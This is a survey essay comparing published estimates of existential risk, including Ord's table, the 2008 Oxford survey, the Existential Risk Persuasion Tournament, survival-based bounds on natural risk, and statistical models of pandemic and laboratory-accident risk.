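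Fodor's estimate for pandemics has five steps. A pathogen capable of causing extinction must be possible (1%), people must become able to make it this century (10%), somebody must produce and release it (20%), and both public policy (10%) and medicine (10%) must fail to stop it. His strongest argument is that if about 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a disease would have to cause the deaths of more than 99.9999% of humanity. The deadliest disease he knows of that spreads readily between people kills about 90% of those it infects. He also faults Ord for counting the growing number of people who could misuse biotechnology but not the growing number who could use it for defence.

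Will Bradshaw, one of the critics Aird names, agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today. But he found the 1% for the first step oddly confident, since more is physically possible than evolution produces. He also disputed Fodor's claim that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, because the Soviet Union and other states have put great effort into weapons meant to spread widely among civilians. Bradshaw warned that people in biosecurity often can't explain their disagreements in public for fear of helping an attacker, so this debate is harder to judge from the published arguments than the one about artificial intelligence.

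Fodor's procedure is more open than Ord's, so Shah could dispute it line by line. But Fodor's results depend heavily on how he turned words into numbers. He rated three steps in each chain "unlikely", which he took to mean 10%. If he had taken it to mean 30%, both of his estimates would be 27 times higher, and the one for artificial intelligence would be 1.35%. His pandemic figure covers only extinction, while Ord's also includes collapses from which humanity never recovers.

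### MacAskill's 1%

Putting both of Fodor's figures into Ord's table lowers the total to 5.6%, nearly all of it from unforeseen and other human-made risks. A much lower total would require cutting those entries too, and Fodor doesn't examine them.

Aird records a much lower total from the philosopher William MacAskill, who, speaking in 2019 or 2020, put existential risk in the twenty-first century at 1%. With about 80 years of the century left, this is equivalent to 1.25% over a hundred years, roughly a thirteenth of Ord's figure. Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks alone is more than twice MacAskill's adjusted total.

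MacAskill and Ord are both prominent defenders of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority, so this gap can't come from one of them caring less about the subject. Aird's database doesn't break the 1% down by hazard, so we can't tell which hazards they disagree about.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether Ord has enough evidence for his numbers. In his blog series on exaggerated risks, he gives reasons for initial scepticism, then asks whether the arguments for high risk overcome them. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023), he applies this approach to biological risk and concludes that Ord doesn't adequately support either his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics or his 1 in 30 for engineered ones. Thorstad had argued earlier in the series that experts widely consider existential biological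 risk to be low. One reader objected that he based this on only three sources, two of which involved the same researcher.

*Epistemics (Part 10)* (Thorstad, 2025) defends the sceptical starting point. One could make countless strong claims about the long-term future, and most must have very low probabilities because they can't all be true together. Anyone who gives such a claim a substantial probability therefore needs an argument for it. Thorstad's examples include the combined claim that existential risk is as high as 10–20% this century but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for a million years or more.

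Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He said that even a 1% chance justifies concern when the stakes are large enough, and that his numbers were illustrations for people who already found them plausible. This may be a good reason to act, but it doesn't support Ord's one in six, which is about 17 times as high as 1%.

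Thorstad is right that Ord needs evidence, but it isn't obvious how low the starting estimate should be. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that volcanoes pose a very low risk per century, but much weaker evidence about technologies that didn't exist for almost all of that time. Aird makes this point in Ord's defence, but admits that people could have said something similar whenever the world was changing. The strength of Ord's case therefore also depends on his specific reasons for thinking that the coming technologies are dangerous.

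Another difficulty is that a high estimate tends to weaken the case for reducing risk unless the danger is temporary. Thorstad (2022) argues this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* by extending a model that Ord built with Thomas Adamczewski. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would survive five more centuries on average, so preventing a catastrophe now would gain relatively little. At 1% a century, the average would be 99 centuries.

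Ord thinks the current high level of risk is temporary. He gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. He puts the chance of getting through the next hundred years at five in six, which implies that if humanity does so, its chance of success from then on is about 60%. His argument for the importance of this century therefore depends on his optimism about later centuries as well as on the estimates in his table.

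More recently, titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, used Ord's table as an example of the optimiser's curse: when someone ranks several uncertain estimates, the highest is likely to be on top partly because it is too high. In titotal's model, ranking overstates the top threat by a median factor of more than 50,000. Correcting for this would reduce Ord's highest estimate from 10% to about one in 500,000. titotal, who disclaims expertise, calls the factor highly uncertain and says it could be orders of magnitude higher or lower.

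The size of the effect depends on how large the errors are. If Ord's entries are accurate to within a factor of three, ranking them can't overstate the largest by more than that. A factor of 50,000 requires errors of many orders of magnitude, so titotal's criticism depends on the question Aird raised about Ord's caption.

### What Ord has changed since 2020

In a talk in February 2024, Ord revisited his estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. He repeated his old figures instead of giving new ones, because he had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much. He said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had changed a great deal without a clear direction.

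His reasons for judging nuclear risk to be higher included Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the collapse of arms control funding after the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of it. He also expected arsenals to grow once the last major treaty between the United States and Russia expired. His original estimate had relied partly on the limited size of current arsenals.

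Covid exposed weak institutions, but researchers also produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had generally expected them to take at least two. Ord worried that language models would help more people engineer pathogens.

Ord's original scenario for artificial intelligence involved agents trained to pursue a reward. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which weren't inherently agents and had absorbed a great deal about human values from text. Ord thought this was mixed news, because people would probably be able to build powerful agents from them, as companies have since done. He thought the race between the largest technology companies was bad for safety and the new attention from governments was good.

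Ord soon qualified his verdict on the climate. A reader commented on *The Precipice Revisited* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now expected serious impacts at lower temperatures than before. Ord agreed that this looked like a serious change for the worse and wrote that "mixed" might be a better summary.

Another commenter, Vasco, said he had stopped deferring to Ord after investigating the risks himself. He put the yearly probability of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, more than 800,000 times lower than the yearly equivalent of Ord's estimate. Others replied that such a low figure requires extreme confidence in the model behind it. They have a point, because giving even 1% weight to Ord's figure would make Vasco's estimate about 8,000 times higher. Vasco answered that a model that conflicts with the historical record of wars may deserve far less than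 1% weight.

This dispute hardly affects the total. Setting the estimate for nuclear war to zero would lower the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, and tripling it would raise the total by less than 0.2. The total depends mainly on the estimate for artificial intelligence, and Ord neither gave a new number for that risk nor said whether it had gone up or down.

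## The 2008 Oxford survey and other group estimates

Ord's and Rees's totals each depend on one person's judgement. One way to reduce that dependence is to ask many people and take the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Beard and colleagues explain that if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, their errors tend to cancel out and a larger group comes closer to the truth. But if people share a bias or influence one another, a larger group may be no more accurate, and can even be less accurate.

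### The survey and its results

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists topics ranging from nuclear terrorism and pandemics to supernovae and the long-term fate of the universe. The scholars came from many disciplines, so an expert on one hazard was probably not an expert on most of the others.

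*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey of participants at the conference. They gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and human extinction. A billion people were about 15% of the world's population at the time. The table gives the medians. Its last column, which is not in the original, divides the median for extinction by the median for at least a billion deaths.

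| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction as a share of the billion-death risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
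| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| **Any cause** | | | **19%** | |

A 19% risk of extinction over the 92 years to 2100 is equivalent to about 20.5% a century at a constant rate. That is higher than Ord's one in six, although Ord's figure covers other existential catastrophes as well as extinction.

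The last column is only a rough guide to how likely participants thought extinction would be if a disaster killed a billion people, because dividing two medians isn't the same as taking the median of each participant's ratio. Still, the differences are large. The median participant thought humanity would almost certainly survive a natural pandemic that killed a billion people. For superintelligent AI the two medians are equal, as if any system that killed a billion people would go on to kill everybody. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument at the conference, saying there would be no final battle with an unfriendly AI and nowhere to hide from it, according to *The End of Humanity*, Ronald Bailey's dispatch for *Reason*.

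We can check the estimates in the million-death column against events long before 2100, but those events provide little evidence about extinction. Covid-19 has killed several million people, so unless somebody engineered the virus, the natural pandemic to which the median participant gave a 60% chance has already happened. The 98% for wars was an easy forecast, since an average of 11,000 deaths a year would add up to a million by 2100.

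Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers as grey dots in an appendix but do not say how many people answered. The web page that announced the results, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, doesn't say either. Without that number, or the number of people who received the survey, a reader can't calculate a response rate or judge how much a few more answers might have changed the medians.

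### Whether the medians fit together

The eight extinction medians add up to 17.6%. Nuclear wars are already part of "all wars", so they should be left out, which reduces the sum to 16.6%. If the remaining seven hazards are independent, the product rule gives a combined probability of 15.6%. To reach the stated total of 19%, hazards missing from the list would need a combined probability of about 4%.

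Participants suggested adding several risks, including totalitarian world government, climate-induced disasters, asteroid impacts and physics research. Sandberg also recalled a strong interest in unknown dangers. His blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (Sandberg, 2008), published four days after the conference, lists "other bangs", meaning extinction events nobody has thought of yet, among the top concerns. Ord later put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 3.3%.

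But nuclear wars may not be the only overlap. The medians are 4% for all wars and 1% for nuclear wars, which seems to leave about three percentage points for other wars. Conventional weapons seem unlikely to kill everybody, so participants may have been thinking of wars fought with engineered diseases or nanotechnology, which have their own rows. If so, it would be better to keep the nuclear row and leave out "all wars". The combined risk then falls to 12.9%, and the missing hazards would need a combined risk of about 7%.

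Even if three people treat the risks from AI and from a pandemic as mutually exclusive, so that each person's total is the sum of their two answers, the group's median total need not equal the sum of its medians for the two risks.

| | AI | Pandemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Second person | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Third person | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **1%** | **11%** |

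Each of the three people gave answers that are consistent with one another, yet the medians for the two hazards add up to 2% and the median total is 11%. If the third person had answered 10% for both hazards, the medians would have added up to 20%, and the median total would still have been 11%.

So the fairly small gap between 15.6% and 19% doesn't show whether each participant's answers were coherent, and neither would a large one. Testing that would require each person's full set of answers. Averages would add up in this example, but one participant who was nearly certain of extinction could raise an average considerably, which is a good reason to prefer medians.

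Beard and colleagues point out a similar problem with conditional estimates. If you multiply a group's median probability that people will build superintelligence by its median probability that superintelligence would then cause extinction, the result can differ substantially from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence.

### Blank answers and biases

Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers from the medians, although they acknowledge that some participants may have left a blank to mean zero. Counting those blanks as zeros could lower the medians a lot. Suppose 60 people answer a question and another 20 leave it blank because they think the disaster is impossible. The median is around the 30th lowest written answer without the 20 zeros, and around the 20th lowest with them. If there were more zeros than written answers, the median would be zero. The effect would be greatest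 for hazards that many participants dismissed as fantasy, perhaps nanotechnology or superintelligence, which have the two highest medians.

Sandberg and Bostrom also warn about unpacking bias, the tendency of people to judge an outcome more likely when they see its possible causes listed than when they see only a general description. If I ask for the chance that something will damage your house this year, you might say 2%. If I ask separately about fire, flooding, storms, burst pipes and everything else, your answers might add up to 5%, because each item brings to mind cases you had overlooked.

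The survey splits nanotechnology into two rows but gives superintelligent AI only one. The two nanotechnology medians add up to 5.5%, and a single row might well have produced a lower figure. If participants went through the listed hazards before answering the last question, on total risk, the list could have raised that estimate too. Unpacking bias usually makes the estimates for separate hazards add up to more than the estimate of total risk. Here they add up to less, but the hazards missing from the list could easily hide the effect.

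Another bias they mention is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Participants were at a conference full of vivid examples. Reason describes presenters who acknowledged that nuclear war and nuclear terrorism would be catastrophic but would not cause extinction, whereas AI and nanotechnology could. The survey medians follow the same pattern, with 5% each for AI and nanotechnology weapons, 1% for nuclear wars and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. The speakers may have persuaded the participants, or most participants may have already agreed with them. Either way, the survey provides little independent confirmation of the speakers' views.

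People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to take them more seriously than their colleagues do. Sandberg himself wrote in his post that merely having people estimate likelihoods invites cognitive biases, politics and "mixing up probability with concern".

The 19% is therefore best read as the opinion of an unknown number of interested people in 2008. The survey's ranking of risks is also dated. The median participant thought nanotechnology weapons were as dangerous as superintelligent AI. Twelve years later, Ord put the risk from AI at 10% and the combined risk from five other hazards, including nanotechnology, at 2%.

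### Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, consulted far more widely before giving probabilities. Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the Global Challenges Foundation, which published the report, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the chapter on the individual risks. They reviewed the scientific literature and the organisations working on global challenges. They also held two workshops on consecutive days in January 2014, one at the institute and one at the London office of the reinsurer Munich Re.

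Their list contains extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic, global system collapse, major asteroid impact, supervolcanoes, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence, unknown consequences and bad global governance in the future. They left out hazards whose impact would be too limited, such as tsunamis, and hazards that other entries already covered. They also left out hazards that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts. This makes sense in a report meant to inspire action, but it means the twelve risks are not a complete list from which to calculate a total.

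All twelve risks could have an impact that is "infinite" for all practical purposes. Pamlin and Armstrong trace this category to LA-602, a report from the American project that built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller had calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end human life. The scientists who checked his work concluded that he was wrong, but they called further work on the subject highly desirable.

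Calling an impact infinite conveys the stakes but doesn't help anyone choose between risks, because an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. On a literal reading, a hazard with a probability of one in a million would deserve as much attention as one with a probability of one in ten. To set priorities among the twelve risks, readers need to know how the probabilities differ.

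Those probabilities are hard to estimate because most of the danger is indirect. Pamlin and Armstrong think none of the twelve risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot. They worry that a disaster could destabilise social and ecological systems so much that an infinite impact follows. An estimate therefore depends on how often a worldwide collapse becomes permanent, and no past case shows that.

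Beard and colleagues describe the process as a mixture of literature review, workshops and individual subjective judgements, and criticise its "lack of a transparent methodology" for establishing probabilities. Readers can see who took part and why each hazard is on the list, but not how the discussions produced the estimates. The consultation may have improved them, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

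Pamlin and Armstrong called their figures "placeholder estimates" and planned to refine them with expert elicitation, fault trees and simulations. Rowe and Beard consider placeholders a legitimate use of probabilities because they let researchers continue working on other aspects of a risk before anybody has a good estimate.

Beard and colleagues suggest that any update use the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers must justify them, and everyone may revise. Another option is the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss their differences directly and then submit final estimates anonymously, without having to reach a consensus.

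Neither method would make the experts independent of earlier estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong thank, among others, Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 survey report, and Ord, who published his own estimates five years after theirs. Bostrom helped to set up the collaboration. Agreement within such a small circle is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

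When Beard and colleagues published their review in 2020, no superforecasters had estimated the probability of human extinction. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and existential risk in general.

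The tournament lasted about four months and had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each mixed team read the arguments of another. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They also received background material, including earlier expert estimates where these existed, so they were better informed than the people at the 2008 conference but not independent of previous numbers.

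Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the question concerns extinction by 2100. The forecasting site Metaculus has the same problem with its own extinction question and, as Beard and colleagues note, can only ask users to forecast "in good faith". The tournament's organisers rewarded well-argued explanations and accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. This gave participants a reason to understand opposing views, but someone can predict a group's opinion perfectly even if the group is wrong.

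The table gives the median probabilities of extinction by 2100. For each hazard, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |

The groups were closer on catastrophes that humanity might survive. The superforecasters' median probability for an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years was 9%, and the experts' was 20%, about twice as high. Much of the disagreement over extinction was therefore about whether anybody would survive such a catastrophe. Dividing the extinction medians by these figures suggests that superforecasters gave humanity about an 11% chance of dying out if one happened, and experts about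 30%.

The experts' 6% is still less than a third of the 19% from 2008. The shorter period explains little of this, since 6% over 78 years is equivalent to 7.6% a century. For the hazards both groups considered, the 2008 medians are only about twice as high: 5% against 3% for AI, 2% against 1% for engineered pandemics and 1% against 0.55% for nuclear war. But the 2008 list has separate rows for nanotechnology and for wars in general, and their medians add up to 9.5%. Some of the difference between the totals may therefore come from hazards that worried people in 2008 and have since attracted less attention. Better deliberation could also have lowered the estimates, but the people, the year and the procedure all changed, so we can't separate their effects.

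### Why months of debate didn't settle the matter

Neither group changed the other's mind much. After four months of argument, with rewards for persuasion, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. The medians also don't show how widely answers varied within each group, where some differed by many orders of magnitude.

This is a more informative result than the 2008 survey could have produced. In an ordinary poll, people may disagree simply because they have never heard the other side's arguments. These participants had read and debated those arguments for months, so a lack of exposure is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. However, Beard and colleagues warn that deliberation sometimes drives people towards the most extreme views under discussion, as they begin to identify with opposing camps.

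There are reasons to distrust both groups. People who think extinction is very unlikely seldom make a career of studying it, so the experts were probably more worried than average before they learned anything specialised. They may still be right, since they also know the subject best. The superforecasters weren't selected for their concern about extinction, but their record comes from very different questions. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters become significantly less accurate when forecasting more than 12 months ahead.

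The superforecasters' record is also little evidence of how accurate they are on very small probabilities. Their median for extinction by an engineered pathogen was 0.01%, or one in 10,000. You would need tens of thousands of forecasts of that kind to check them.

Public estimates don't settle the matter either, because they depend heavily on how the question is asked. A sample of the general public gave a median probability of 5% for extinction by 2100, close to the experts' figure, but the median fell to about one in 30 million when the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events.

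In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-range forecasts with what had happened since. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems did so in July 2025. This is some evidence that AI will develop faster than the superforecasters expected, which would leave more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the short-range questions, and participants with better scores were not consistently more or less worried about extinction. The scores therefore give no clear reason to prefer the experts' 6% to the superforecasters' 1%.

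## Natural hazards, physics experiments and pandemics: estimates from records

Researchers can estimate the risk from some hazards using records of past events instead of collecting opinions. The simplest method is to count the events and divide by the length of the record. If asteroids of a certain size have hit the Earth four times in two million years, the chance of a hit next year is about one in 500,000, provided conditions haven't changed.

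We can't estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are necessarily none. But a long record of survival can still show that the risk isn't high.

### What humanity's survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the risk from natural causes could be. They assume a constant yearly risk $\mu$, which gives this chance of surviving $t$ years:

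$$P(\text{survival for } t \text{ years}) = e^{-\mu t}$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving that long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that level too, but this is much less certain. The same reasoning gives a lower upper limit on the risk when it is applied to a longer record of survival.

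| Record | Yearly risk that leaves a one in a million chance of survival | Yearly risk that leaves a one in ten chance | The one in ten limit, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| *Homo sapiens*, older fossils, 315,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

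The best-known of these limits, one in 870,000 a year, uses the longest record and the weaker test. It equals about one in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural risk.

The survival of the whole genus doesn't show that any one species is safe, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. At a constant rate, this means a yearly risk between one in 890,000 and one in 1.4 million, not far below the tightest limit. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals, about one in 560,000, is above that limit. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything.

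### The anthropic shadow

The anthropic shadow, a bias that Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed in 2010, could undermine this calculation. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists will always find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous their world is. If this bias is strong enough, we can learn nothing about the risk from our long record of survival.

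Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this bias with models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. In the simplest model, this has the same small probability of happening each year. Suppose it would take a million years on average, but extinction typically comes after a thousand. Nearly all such species would die out first. The few that developed science would do so after only about a thousand years on average, so their scientists would find a very short record of survival. Our own record is long, so it is still evidence against a high risk. In this model, the bias raises the limit of one in 14,000 by at most a fifth, and the limit of one in 87,000 by less than a factor of two.

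The answer fails if science always takes the same time to develop. If that time is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of a 200,000-year record are evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. At a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is $e^{-20}$, or about one in 500 million. If we allow for luck that extreme, we should also allow for a species developing science early by luck. The timing of human culture varied a great deal. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only 45,000 years ago.

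This is a good argument against models in which science always takes a fixed time to develop, but a weaker one against models in which early science is only rare. One model that would undermine the limit gives about a 1% chance of science within 100,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call such models overconfident, but a 1% chance isn't absurd.

Other species provide better evidence, because we could be here to study them whether or not they had survived. Mammal extinction rates are well below the limit of one in 14,000. So is the frequency of mass extinctions, which is about one every 30 million years even if the 13 smaller ones are included.

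A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warns that it leaves out how old hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A small asteroid could now be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation, and air travel can spread a disease that might once have died out locally.

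Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but point out that, given their limits, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the risk by at least 14 for a natural disease to have a one in 1,000 chance of killing everybody each year, or by 870 if the tightest limit is right. Most of the risk would then be human-made.

### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroids at least a kilometre wide hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance in an average century. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of them, which lowers the estimate for the coming century to about one in 120,000. This estimate is firm because it is based on known orbits, as is the one for larger asteroids.

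The effects of an impact are less certain. Some researchers think that a one-kilometre asteroid would not cause a global catastrophe. Impacts that throw up enough dust to severely disrupt photosynthesis are much rarer, occurring about once every 15 million years.

Researchers can't forecast eruptions by plotting orbits, as they can with asteroid impacts, and they disagree even about how often eruptions happen on average. In 2004, Ben Mason and colleagues estimated that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 1.1 million years. In 2018, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated once every 17,000 years, a rate about 65 times as high. Beard and colleagues write that existential risk researchers often cite a frequency estimate by Decker that many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

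Ord puts the existential risk from supervolcanoes at one in 10,000 a century. If Rougier's eruption rate is right, that figure implies that fewer than 2% of these eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. If Mason's is right, the risk would be slightly below Ord's figure even if every eruption caused one.

The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity. However, archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no population collapse at that time. If Rougier's frequency is right, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about a dozen eruptions above the threshold. Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, are a more plausible cause of human extinction, but they occur once every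 20 to 30 million years.

### Particle colliders

A new physics experiment has no record, but similar events may have happened in nature. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York in 2000, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing violent collisions for billions of years, so physicists used them to set an upper limit on the risk.

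The comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon keeps moving at great speed and might pass through harmlessly, while two beams that collide head-on can leave debris nearly at rest. Physicists therefore had to make assumptions about how strangelets behave, or look for natural collisions that were closer to head-on.

Robert Jaffe and colleagues based their argument on the Moon's survival. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered collisions in space. Any strangelets these produced would eventually fall into stars and make them explode more often than astronomers observe. The published limits on the probability of catastrophe ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 50 million.

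The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that these limits are less reassuring than they seem. With six billion people then alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everybody is equivalent to 120 expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance is equivalent to 60,000. He argued that, to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in ten billion a year, even if future generations were given no weight.

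Kent's objection doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous. The limits are only the highest risk consistent with the astronomical evidence, and Jaffe's team relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking a catastrophe impossible. But theories can be wrong, and Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued in 2010 that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the calculation is mistaken.

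The anthropic shadow matters here too. The evidence from stars avoids it because we could observe other stars exploding. But some physicists also considered vacuum collapse, a change in empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy us before we saw it. Max Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this in 2005 by looking at when planets formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that such a disaster happens less than once in a billion years.

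### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

The Western Abenaki of North America lost 98% of their population to European diseases, and a disease seems to have wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island. These were small populations in limited areas, however, and no disease has come close to killing everybody. Researchers who estimate that risk from records have to extrapolate from much smaller events.

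Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did this with a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor:

$$P(\text{deaths} > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

Earlier research put $\alpha$ at about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year, and a 10% chance that humanity would eventually die out if an attack killed more than five billion people. This gives a yearly extinction risk of:

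$$1 \times (5\times10^9)^{-0.5} \times 0.1 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

For war, $\alpha$ is 0.41. They assumed one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for a death toll above five billion, and again a 10% chance of extinction afterwards:

$$0.5 \times (5\times10^9)^{-0.41} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Over a century, these figures come to about 0.014% for terrorism and 0.005% for war.

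Small changes in $\alpha$ make a large difference because the formula extrapolates far beyond the data. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the terrorism estimate about ninefold. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 incidents in the bioterrorism record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use killed anybody. Counting only fatal attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold.

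The choice of a power law matters even more. Beard and colleagues mention a study by Bagus that instead used an exponential distribution for deaths in influenza pandemics. Under an exponential distribution with an average of ten million deaths, the chance of exceeding five billion is $e^{-500}$, which is effectively zero. We can't determine from records of smaller disasters which distribution is right at five billion deaths.

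Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the existential risk from research on dangerous pathogens. They began with a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that a laboratory accident in the United States causes a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The resulting risk is between 0.00016% and 0.008% a century.

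Their third source was the 2008 Oxford survey, in which the median estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic was 2%, about 12,500 times their lowest estimate. The range is so wide because the methods share almost no inputs, and each calculation depends on a guess about whether a terrible pandemic would cause extinction.

### A disagreement of seven orders of magnitude

Even people who agree on the method can get wildly different answers. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the chance that research on transmissible influenza would start a pandemic by accident:

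$$P(\text{pandemic}) = P(\text{worker infected}) \times P(\text{spread} \mid \text{worker infected})$$

American records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. In models, the chance that an infection would spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year of an infection that spreads widely.

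When Marc Lipsitch presented these estimates in December 2014, the virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory does this research, said he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers". The following month, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he used the same formula to conclude that an infection from his laboratory would spread to others less than once every 33 billion years.

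The table shows how he got there. It compares the lower ends of the two ranges and converts both to laboratory-years.

| Step | Fouchier's change | Times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Counts fewer than one infection instead of four, because none involved a virus | 4 |
| Infection | Ten people with access instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 |
| Infection | Better equipment and training | 10 |
| Infection | Vaccinated staff | 2.9 |
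| Infection | Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 |
| Spread | Treated staff release less virus | 100 |
| Spread | Quarantine | 100 |
| Spread | The virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 2 |
| **Both** | **All changes together** | **About 40 million** |

Fouchier's changes make infection about 2,000 times less likely and onward spread about 20,000 times less likely. The two factors of 100 account for half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

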